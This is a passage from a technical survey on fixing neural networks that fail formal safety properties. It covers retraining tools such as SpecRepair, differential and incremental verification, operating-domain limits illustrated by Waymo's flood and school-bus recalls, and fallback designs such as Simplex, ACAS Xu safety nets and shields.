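For the drone, a wind of 12 gives a distance of 1 metre and a penalty of μ, while a wind of 11 gives 1.5 metres and half that penalty. Each weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training fails to correct its counterexample. The search is fast but can miss failures, so SpecRepair calls a verifier when the search finds no more counterexamples. If the verifier finds another, training resumes.

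On ACAS Xu, SpecRepair succeeded in 28 of 36 cases, with a median agreement of 99.5 per cent and a median time of just under ten minutes. Six cases reached the three-hour limit, and the verifier could not decide the other two. All 28 successes concerned property 2. SpecRepair solved none of the three cases that involved other properties, which were property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties. These properties include the two that took Yang and colleagues the longest, so the exact method seems worth the time it takes when a property covers a large part of the domain. However, the two teams used different computers and verifiers.

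A developer who counted only successful proofs would have preferred an older tool, nRepair, which succeeded in 29 of the same cases and took a median of just ten seconds. But its median agreement was 87.6 per cent.

The loss of accuracy can grow with the number of failures corrected. On a network that read 97.8 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, median accuracy fell to 96.0 per cent when SpecRepair corrected the region around one image, and to 93.1 per cent when it corrected the regions around ten at once. But retraining can also raise accuracy. One photo classifier's accuracy rose from 58.6 to 69.6 per cent, probably because the extra training also taught it more about ordinary photos.

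### When retraining is the better choice

Researchers disagree about whether retraining does more damage than directly changing a few weights. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, argue that it does, because retraining alters all the weights indiscriminately and can introduce new bad behaviour. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues argue the opposite, because methods that minimise the change in the weights ignore the original training data and so cannot account for which behaviour matters. Both arguments are plausible, and the better choice probably depends on why the network fails.

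When there are many scattered failure regions, retraining has an advantage over patching because it does not enlarge the network. Scattered failures also suggest a general flaw in what the network has learned, which local patches would not correct.

Retraining also makes sense when the training data had a gap. If the drone's developer never collected examples in winds above 10, new examples from those winds address the cause, but they need correct labels. Yang and colleagues use the nearest permitted output, which for the drone is just over 2 metres and may be a poor choice in a strong wind. BIRDNN, the tool by Liang and colleagues, copies the output of a nearby input that the network handles correctly. For ACAS Xu, the developer can do better by looking up the advisory in the original table. But some advisories in the ACAS X tables were wrong, and retraining on them would teach the network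 the same mistakes.

Sometimes the training objective is the problem. If the loss is an average over all examples, and the failure region contains one example in 10,000, the network can get that region badly wrong while barely raising the loss. More training on the same loss won't help much. Yang and colleagues and SpecRepair change the objective by adding a penalty for violating the property.

Direct repair is usually more attractive than retraining when the network has a single compact failure region and otherwise works well, especially if the developer no longer has the training data.

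### Failures that move

Retraining can change every weight, so the old map is no longer guaranteed to hold for the new network. A box that was safe before can now contain failures. Direct repairs have the same problem unless, like Fu and Li's patches, they come with a proof that other regions stay the same.

Suppose the drone has a larger network, and retraining removes the failures between 10 and 12 metres per second but creates a new failure region between 8 and 8.2. The failure region is now a tenth of its former size, but under the wind distribution assumed earlier, the share of inspections affected has risen from 0.4 to 2 per cent. If the developer verified only the old region, or replayed only the old counterexamples, the retraining would look like a complete success.

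To find such failures, the developer can lay the new map over the old one:

| Old map | New map | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | The failure is gone |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The failure remains |
| Safe | Unsafe | The failure is new |
| Safe | Safe | The property still holds, but the output may have changed |

The boxes on the two maps will rarely line up, because the tool chooses its cuts separately for each network. The developer has to cut each map along the other's borders before comparing them. Boxes that change from safe to undecided need further cutting before the developer can call them new failures.

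A new failure beside the old region suggests that training only shifted the region's border, and another round of training with a margin may remove it. A new failure far away suggests that the correction disrupted unrelated behavior. Retraining can also make the network violate a different property, which a new map for the repaired property would not show. Failures may even disappear from every map but show up as collisions in closed-loop simulation.

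### Accepting the new network

Any changed network should go through the same checks, whether the developer repaired or retrained it:

1. Fix the exact version that will run on the device, including any rounding of its weights.
2. Rebuild the map over the full domain, with the same labelling rules and minimum box size as before.
3. Rerun every property, including those that the old network satisfied, and repeat any closed-loop analysis.
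4. Compare the old and new networks wherever the old one behaved correctly.
5. Test the new network on data that played no part in the fix, and estimate again how often it enters each remaining failure region.

Yang and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for each network in their second variant and kept the best result. A developer who chooses settings this way by comparing results on recorded encounters has used those recordings to make the fix, and needs new ones for the final test. If a network fails the final test and goes back for more training, the developer needs new recordings again.

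Sampling also can't replace the second and third steps. BIRDNN estimates the chance that a random input satisfies the property after the repair as

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

where q is the share of sampled inputs that were correct before, v the share of those that the repair broke, and u the share of the failing ones that it corrected. If 90 per cent were correct, and the repair broke 1 per cent of these and corrected 95 per cent of the rest, the result is 98.6 per cent. This is a useful measure of progress, but it doesn't show where the other 1.4 per cent lies.

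### Proving how much two networks differ

Differential verification proves a limit on how much the two networks' outputs can differ over a whole region, whereas testing compares them only on chosen inputs. Analysing each network separately and subtracting the output ranges gives very loose limits. The original drone's distance ranges from 1 to 5 metres, and after the repair worked out by hand in the previous section it ranges from 2 to 5. From these ranges alone, the new distance could be anything from 3 metres shorter to 4 metres longer. But both networks always receive the same wind, x, so the new distance exceeds the original by exactly 0.125 · max(0, x − 4), which is always between 0 and 1 metre.

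*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a way to exploit this for larger networks. It pairs each unit in one network with its counterpart in the other and tracks the difference between them layer by layer. When the two networks are identical, the method proves it in a single pass, which the existing tools in its comparison failed to do. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds and made the method much faster.

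Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) built a later tool, VeryDiff. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, they used it to compare ACAS networks with pruned versions, which had some of their weights removed. VeryDiff proved that the scores stayed within a set tolerance in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. On cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster.

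The method does not help check whether both networks give the same advisory, which is the question that matters most for ACAS Xu. Teuber, Kern and colleagues found that tracking differences even slowed this check down, and they argue that the limitation is fundamental. They propose requiring the same answer only where the old network is sufficiently confident, and the method does help with that check. ACAS Xu scores are not confidences, but a similar condition works: if no score changes by more than ε, the advisory stays the same wherever the best score leads the next by more than 2ε.

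Differential verification can also show that parts of the old map still apply. In winds up to 9 metres per second, the original drone stays at least 2.5 metres from the wall. If a verifier proves that retraining changed this distance by less than half a metre, the new drone is also safe in those winds. Inside the old failure region, the developer wants the two networks to behave differently. The method works best when their weights are similar, so a long retraining may make it less useful. *NNV3* (2026), the latest version of the NNV verifier, takes a related approach and can verify a network while allowing its weights to vary.

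### Reusing the old proof

Rebuilding the whole map after every round takes a lot of computation, some of which incremental verification is meant to save. The case splits that a complete verifier makes during a proof form a tree. IVAN, a tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), removes the splits that helped little and starts the new proof from the rest of the tree. The verifier still checks every case on the new network, so an unsuitable tree slows the proof but cannot make it wrong.

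For ACAS Xu networks, IVAN was 9.5 times faster than verifying from scratch when the weights were rounded to 16 bits, and 3.1 times faster when they were rounded to 8 bits. Larger changes reduced the benefit. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight in five image classifiers by 2 per cent, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times faster, but at 10 per cent it was slower on four of the five. They consider even the 2 per cent change larger overall than typical fine-tuning, so IVAN may well save time after a short retraining, though it may not after hundreds of training passes.

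Incremental methods of this kind also require the old and new networks to have the same architecture, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains. They therefore can't be used after repairs that add units, such as Fu and Li's patches.

Reusing information from earlier runs has had mixed results with general-purpose optimisation solvers. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, found that it usually saved time, sometimes even when the network had changed. When the weights change, the solver can keep the search tree, but its old bounds may no longer be valid. Their solver was not among the fastest, and Ugare and colleagues gained almost nothing from a similar experiment with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via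 Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses information from a verifier's earlier queries on the same network, which suits rerunning every property.

A mapping tool could save work in a similar way by starting with the old map's boxes and checking each one on the new network. If most borders have hardly moved, the tool will need few new cuts.

### Fixes that introduce faults

Earlier fixes caused most of the software failures that Adams examined at IBM, which is good reason for all this checking. That proportion does not carry over directly to neural networks because, as Ugare and colleagues point out, a change to a program often affects only a small part of it, while an update to a network usually alters weights in many layers. A fix to a network is riskier in this respect, because a reviewer can read a ten-line correction and think about what it might break, but cannot do this with thousands of slightly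 different weights.

After retraining, a developer with a verifier can check a small network's properties again on every input, which is rarely possible for a large program. The faults most likely to remain are therefore changes that no property forbids, such as advising a strong turn where a weak one would do. The developer has to look for these by comparing the old and new networks' advisories.

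## Narrowing where the system may be used

Repair and retraining take time and can fail. The developer can instead forbid using the system in the conditions where the network fails, either permanently or until a fix is ready. This also gives up whatever the network did well in those conditions, so the developer wants a restriction that covers the failure region and little else.

### Turning a region into a rule

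A verifier describes a failure region in terms of the network's inputs, but the operator can observe or control only some of them. The developer therefore projects the region onto the quantities that the operator can use. If u stands for those quantities and v for the remaining inputs, the projection of a failure region R is

{u : (u, v) ∈ R for at least one v}

The rule must forbid a condition u if the network fails there for even one hidden value v. The developer therefore projects the failure regions onto u, counting undecided boxes as unsafe, and rounds the result outward to a simple limit.

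Suppose the wall-inspecting drone's network has a second input, the payload m in kilograms:

y = 5 − 0.5 · max(0, x + 2m − 4)

The wind x runs from 0 to 12 metres per second and the payload m from 0 to 2 kilograms. The distance y falls below the required 2 metres when x + 2m exceeds 10. An empty drone fails in winds above 10 metres per second, and a fully loaded one in winds above 6. The failure region covers a third of the domain.

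To compare possible rules, the developer also needs the operational profile. Suppose the wind has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, as before, and that 80 per cent of inspections use a camera weighing 0.5 kilograms and the rest a laser scanner weighing 2. All four rules below exclude the whole failure region:

| Rule | Safe domain lost | Safe inspections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wind plus twice the payload at most 10 | 0% | 0% |
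| Wind at most 8 with up to 1 kg, at most 6 with more | 12.5% | 6% |
| Wind at most 6 | 25% | 43% |
| Wind at most 8 and payload at most 1 kg | 50% | 18% |

The third rule is the projection onto wind alone, for an operator who does not know the payload. It keeps more of the domain than the fourth rule but loses more than twice as many inspections, because it grounds the camera on every day with above-average wind. The developer should therefore compare rules by how many inspections they rule out.

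Once the developer has chosen a rule, a sound verifier can check it directly. For the fourth rule, the input condition P becomes 0 ≤ x ≤ 8 and 0 ≤ m ≤ 1, and a single UNSAT answer proves that the network meets the property for every input the rule permits. The proof holds even if the map the developer used to choose the rule is inaccurate.

The limit also has to be enforced. If it is only in the manual, the pilot has to weigh the payload, check the wind and turn down a customer who wants the job finished. Alternatively, the drone's software could block takeoff. It could easily apply the exact rule in the first row, but it would need a reliable wind gauge and scale.

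Projection works badly for ACAS Xu because most of its inputs describe the intruder, and the operator directly controls only the drone's own speed. If a failure region extends over all speeds, its projection forbids flying altogether. Keeping the drone below 1,145 feet per second would rule out every violation of Property 2, because Katz and colleagues defined the property only for speeds at or above that. But all the collisions in Bak and Tran's same-altitude simulations occurred at lower speeds. A limit set at the edge of a property may therefore only move the system into conditions that nobody has checked.

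### When a limit works

A limit on use works if the operator can recognize the border in time, the surroundings cannot push the system across it, and the system has a safe way out when conditions change.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had trouble with a border that it could not observe in time. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the company responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo owned all 3,791 affected vehicles, so it could impose the limit immediately, whereas a manufacturer that had sold them would have had to reach every owner.

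A month later, another empty car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect. The limit relied on warning signs that appeared only after water on the road had become dangerous. Waymo then imposed a much coarser limit by halting its whole Atlanta service (Claims Journal, 2026). It had already paused service in San Antonio, where floodwater had swept one of its cars into a creek.

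Even if the operator can see the border clearly, the wind may rise after take-off, so the take-off limit needs a margin:

take-off limit = border − gauge error − (fastest rise in wind × time to land)

Suppose the gauge can be wrong by 0.5 metres per second, the wind rises by at most 0.25 metres per second each minute, and landing takes four minutes. The margin is then 1.5 metres per second, and the second rule's limits fall from 8 and 6 to 6.5 and 4.5. The share of safe inspections lost rises from 6 to 39 per cent, so the margin rules out far more of them than the rounding did. If gusts can instantly add 3 metres per second, the margin would have to be larger, and the developer would probably do better to have the drone hand over control at run time.

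A safe way out may not exist either. The drone can normally back away from the wall and land, but it can't do so in a narrow shaft. And if the same network controls the retreat, the drone depends on that network in the conditions where the network fails.

Stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous. In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six events in which its cars had driven past closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had failed to recognise the zones or had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

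A rule barring the cars only from construction zones would have relied on them to recognise the zones, which they had failed to do. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo also enabled its remote staff to give more help to a car that has entered one.

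### Failures that no simple rule describes

Narrowing is hardest for networks that process images. Their failure regions are combinations of thousands or millions of pixel values, which may be scattered among inputs the network handles correctly and may not match any condition an operator would recognise, such as rain or darkness. Even if every failure occurred at dusk, the network might handle almost all dusk images correctly, and a ban on driving at dusk would exclude those too.

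Describing such conditions to a verifier is difficult too. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that uses a camera image to compute where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that its output would never be to steer left on a road that bends strongly to the right, but they considered it practically impossible to write "bends strongly to the right" as constraints on pixels. Verifying the network for all pixel values did not help, because this always produced counterexamples that no camera would record, such as images without texture.

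They instead trained a second network to recognise right-hand bends from values in the late layers of the first. They then verified only those late layers, assuming that the values stay within the range seen in training, which a monitor has to check while the car is driving. Under those assumptions, they proved that the Audi network would not suggest steering far to the left in a right-hand bend, but they could not rule out that it would suggest going straight ahead.

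The proof also doesn't cover any bend that the second network fails to detect. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the second network was barely more accurate than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the late layers had discarded information irrelevant to steering. An operating limit that relied on the second network to detect those conditions would be just as unreliable.

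### Operating limits in safety standards

Aviation, road and railway standards all provide for operating limits. Under the machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, the developer defines an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the guidance for not explaining how to define these domains, and proposes a table format for them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) builds ODDs for aircraft from measurable parameters, and contrasts this with road vehicles, whose developers start from driving scenarios. Parameter ranges suit a verifier because they can serve directly as the condition P.

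The guidance is not yet binding. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to the different areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

EASA also expects the test data to cover the whole ODD, but does not specify how a developer can show this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and try it on VerticalCAS, the simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They divide each of its five inputs into intervals, which gives 55,296,000 combinations. They reduce this to 192,000 by treating all nine previous advisories as one and assuming that the intruder flies level.

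They then remove combinations that cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. The ownship can climb or descend by at most 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the greatest altitude difference in feet that can still shrink to the 100-foot collision threshold is therefore

h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

Ten seconds before the aircraft meet, this rules out any intruder more than 633 feet above or below. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6 per cent. The method lists the missing combinations so that the developer can test them.

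A combination counts as covered after a single data point, and Stefani and colleagues stress that this does not show the network behaves correctly there. The two initial simplifications could also hide failures. VerticalCAS uses a different network for each previous advisory, so a combination can count as covered after one test even though eight of the nine networks have never processed it.

Assuming a level intruder is more troubling as part of an ODD. Two networks had passed with a level intruder, but Teuber and colleagues found failures in both when they allowed the intruder to climb or descend. The developer can exclude a physically impossible encounter without further measures, but excluding a climbing intruder would require a rule that other pilots must follow. Stefani and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and explain how to adjust the altitude formula for an intruder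 that changes height.

ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when low sun degrades a camera's image. Its possible remedies include restricting the intended function as well as improving the system. A manufacturer might make lane keeping unavailable on roads without clear markings, and would then have to reassess the remaining risk.

The railway standard EN 50129 calls such limits safety-related application conditions. The supplier lists them in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, and whoever installs, operates or maintains the system must meet them. The argument no longer holds if, say, a railway runs the equipment faster than the conditions allow. The list shows who is responsible for enforcing each limit.

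Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) reach such a limit for unstaffed trains on open tracks in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They would certify the conventional parts under the existing railway standards, and use ISO 21448 and the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600 for the neural network that detects obstacles. They calculate that a redundant camera system could keep the rate of dangerous failures on freight trains below one in 10 million hours. But they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains impossible to certify at present, because nobody has published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection above 120 km/h.

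They chose this limit because the evidence only covers speeds up to 120, though the detector might also work well at 130. The limit is unusually practical because the train measures its own speed, other traffic cannot push it above 120, and it can brake if it goes too fast.

### Robotaxis and school buses in Austin

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The company wanted to fix the software, while the school district wanted the cars off the road at school times until the fix worked. People found these failures in operation, without a verifier. Waymo's fleet monitoring picked up the first known case in September, and cameras on the district's buses recorded others. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, citing media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Without a map of the failure region, neither side could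 know how large it was or whether a software update had removed it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release on 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

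Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some cars may not yet have had the correction then. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

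These hours would have made a workable limit, because anyone can check a clock and a car can finish its trip and park in time. But the limit would also have ruled out more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, to avoid encounters that usually last about a minute.

Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it had a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service. The district's police chief told WSMV that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

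Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December that formally covered the software fix it had already installed. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Its recall report mentions that its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but gives no figures. The recall report lists 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

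The violations continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, describes one at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent its remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five cars with human drivers. The district's limit would have prevented the Waymo violation because it would have covered that time of day. Correcting how the car predicts other vehicles would not have prevented it, because the mistake was the employee's.

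In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. The correction may still have had an effect, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the inquiry is not a finding, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

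Even so, the later violations support the district's view that Waymo should have restricted the use of its cars first and lifted the restriction once the updated cars had a good record. Waymo did much the same on freeways a few months later, keeping its cars off them until it had new software to install.

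## Abstaining inside the region and handing over to a fallback

Abstention covers cases that a limit on use cannot, such as a gust that hits the drone in mid-flight. The developer can leave the network as it is, but has to supply a fallback that works in the region where the network fails.

### The test at each step

Whenever the network is due to act, the software does the following:

1. Read the current input x.
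2. Check whether x lies in a stored unsafe box.
3. If it does, use the fallback's output. Otherwise, use the network's.

A box has a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each input, so x lies inside it when

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every input i

The combined system meets the property everywhere if the network meets it outside the stored boxes and the fallback meets it inside them. The developer therefore has to store the undecided boxes as well, because leaving out an unsafe one would let the network violate the property there. Storing a safe box only means using the fallback unnecessarily.

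With five inputs, checking one box takes at most ten comparisons, but checking a map with 60,000 unsafe boxes could take 600,000 at every step. Developers therefore merge neighbouring boxes into fewer, larger ones, which makes the fallback run more often.

For the wall-inspecting drone with a payload, the network fails in 12 per cent of inspections. A single box around the failure region has to cover all winds above 6, so the fallback takes over in half of all inspections. Two boxes, matching the separate wind limits for light and heavy payloads in the previous section, reduce that share to 17 per cent.

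### When a map is worth storing

The drone's software can do this without a map. Its property requires the distance to be at least 2 metres, so the software can compare each output with 2 and intervene if it is smaller. A map is useful when the onboard software can't check the output itself, or can't do so fast enough. To check an ACAS Xu advisory, for example, the aircraft would have to carry the table that the network was meant to replace.

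Many systems abstain without a map of failure regions, when the network's own score or a separate estimate suggests low confidence. This is often the only option for images, where nobody can draw such a map. But a network can be confidently wrong. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) point out in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that malicious changes to an input, too small for a person to notice, can produce a wrong output with a very high confidence score. A stored box blocks the network regardless of its confidence score. However, a map covers only the property and the domain that the developer gave the verifier, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs can still be a useful addition.

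### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers used fallbacks long before anyone could verify a neural network. The Simplex architecture, from 1994, was a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It combines a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple controller that is known to be safe, and a monitor that switches between them.

Nesti and colleagues used it with a neural network that balances a pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a rod hinged to the end of the arm has to stay upright. The safe controller can rescue the rod from some states but not from others. The researchers approximated the recoverable states by an ellipsoid:

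xᵀPx < 1

Here x contains the two angles and their rates of change, measured from the balanced position, and P is a matrix that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible within the recoverable region. The left side is 0 when the rod is balanced and reaches 1 at the ellipsoid's edge, where the monitor hands over to the safe controller.

This region depends only on the pendulum and the safe controller, not on where the network fails, so it would be the same for any network, even one with random weights. That is convenient when no map exists, but the monitor takes control away from the network at the region's edge even if the network would not have failed. A verifier's map shows where the network fails but not whether the fallback can still recover from there, so a developer who relies on a map also needs to know the fallback's recoverable region.

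Lal, McKinnis and colleagues pursue a similar goal for an aircraft that switches between a neural network and a classical controller. They want the network to fly the aircraft for as long as possible while it always remains recoverable within a fixed time.

The fallback also has to keep running when something stops the network. Nesti and colleagues ran the network under Linux and put the safe controller and the monitor in a separate virtual machine on the same chip. The monitor also switches to the safe controller if the network's output is late. In 10,000 samples, the slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4 milliseconds available.

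### ACAS Xu with part of its table

For ACAS Xu, the obvious fallback is the original table. An aircraft that carried the whole table would not need the network, but the fallback needs only the entries where the network disagrees with the table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) designed such a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, and they call the stored part of the table a safety net.

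They fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero. This left three inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction and its heading. They cut this space along the table's own grid lines into 304,000 boxes. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table leaves only one possible advisory. In the others, the corners have different advisories, and the network may give any of them. A box passes if

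advisories the network can give in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives at its corners

DeepPoly, a fast verifier that uses outer bounds, went through all the boxes in about a quarter of an hour for each network. Two exact verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, then needed between 48 and 63 hours for the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided. Boxes that failed went into storage, at 24 bytes each: three coordinates for each of two opposite corners, with four bytes per coordinate. Dividing the reported storage by 24 gives the number of boxes:

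| Network | Storage for failed boxes | Failed boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ACAS Xu network | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 13% |
| Two better-trained networks | about 4 kB each | about 170 each | 0.06% |

Training on the whole table produced the better networks. Overfitting, which developers normally try to avoid, was desirable here because the network never receives an input outside the table.

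The figures for the better networks are uncertain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites 162 and 39 kB from the same study, which would mean about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes at 24 bytes each. Even with those counts, no more than about 2 per cent of the boxes failed. The 24 bytes exclude the table entries themselves, so the real safety net is somewhat larger.

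A more serious limitation is that the check covers only one pair of speeds, so it doesn't prove safety at others. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advisories, but many of the unsafe situations that Bak and Tran found combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder. Dividing both speeds along the grid as well would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. Storage also grows, to about 65 MB for the hybrid with one input still fixed, according to a later thesis cited by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*.

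The hybrid has a clear argument for certification. Regulators already recognise the table, so Damour and colleagues treat it as the requirement, which a system meets if it always agrees with the table. They also compared the hybrid with the table in simulated encounters, in case agreement alone did not satisfy regulators. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues fit this argument to a draft of the aviation industry's standard for machine learning, and warn that the argument may have to change with the final text.

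### Safety nets for open-source systems

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) works on the same problem with systems that anyone can download. *Architectural Challenges in Developing an AI-based Collision Avoidance System* (Janson, Ahlbrecht and Durak, 2023) describes DLR's OpenCAS, a collision-avoidance system made of several neural networks. Christensen and colleagues have since published complete safety nets for two simplified systems: HCAS, which gives turn advisories, and VerticalCAS, which gives climb or descend advisories.

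They did without a verifier. Instead of proving anything about boxes, they ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where the advisory differed from the table's:

| | HCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points stored | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of networks and stored points | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

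The software finds stored points with a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits them in half along one input at a time, so it doesn't have to search the whole list. Each answer, including the time to run the network, took 20 to 46 microseconds on average on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one answer per second.

A worse network requires more stored points but does not weaken the guarantee, and Christensen and colleagues note that even their poorest network could be certified in this way. But the guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the software rounds every measurement to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. The HCAS grid has 41 values for the intruder's direction, on average 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by about 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, this shifts the position it uses for the intruder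 sideways by almost 800 feet, which is more than the 500 feet of horizontal separation that counts towards a near mid-air collision.

The savings are also less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table requires, but HCAS and VerticalCAS are much smaller systems. HCAS, for instance, allows only one speed for each aircraft. A plain list of the table's advisories, with one byte per grid point, would give the same answers and take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the safety net in each case. A tighter storage format could shrink the VerticalCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but a list with half a byte per advisory would take 17 MiB. Networks might do better on the full system, which has far more states, but Christensen and colleagues have not tried this and expect a production version to be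 considerably larger than theirs.

### A compressed table instead of a network

Boniol and colleagues compress the real ACAS Xu tables without a network or any approximation. They use binary decision diagrams, which reach a result by testing one bit at a time. Each of the five tables, one for each previous advisory, covers nearly 90 million states, and a state's position in the table takes 30 bits to write. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagram are identical and need storing only once. This makes it much smaller than a diagram that tested all 30 bits separately for every state. Testing the bits in a better order cut the diagram for one table from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

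The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each original table. Most of the reduction comes from storing only the winning advisory instead of all the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a fair comparison would count about 94 MB per table, which still makes the diagrams more than 30 times smaller. They checked the resulting program against every table entry. On four small onboard computers, it returned an advisory in 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for a neural network.

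Five of the original ACAS Xu networks were also compared with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it calls for a turn. The networks date from an early prototype, so later changes to the tables may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, the result shows that a high average can hide poor performance in the states that matter most.

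An exact copy of the table has no failure regions relative to the table, so it needs neither a map of them nor a safety net. For a single intruder, a network seems to add nothing to such a copy. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for all of them before it chooses an advisory. The diagrams no longer contain the scores, so they cannot do this or interpolate between grid points. Storing the scores would take about 15 extra bits and make the diagrams much larger, and Boniol and colleagues leave this problem open. The final networks of Christensen and colleagues have the same weakness because they also learn only the winning advisory.

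### A shield for the unsafe regions

Most networks that learn by trial and error never had a table to fall back on. For the five navigation agents that had no collisions in 100 trials but failed verification, Corsi and colleagues used a shield as the fallback. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action against formal safety rules and replaces any action that would break them. If the agent is about to turn left toward an obstacle, the shield might make it turn right.

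A shield that checks every action prevented all collisions, but it made the agents 31 to 40 times slower. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions, so most of this work was unnecessary. Corsi and colleagues therefore switched it on only in the unsafe regions of a map, which they prepared as follows:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling tool described earlier, divided the input domain into boxes that were probably safe and boxes that were unsafe.
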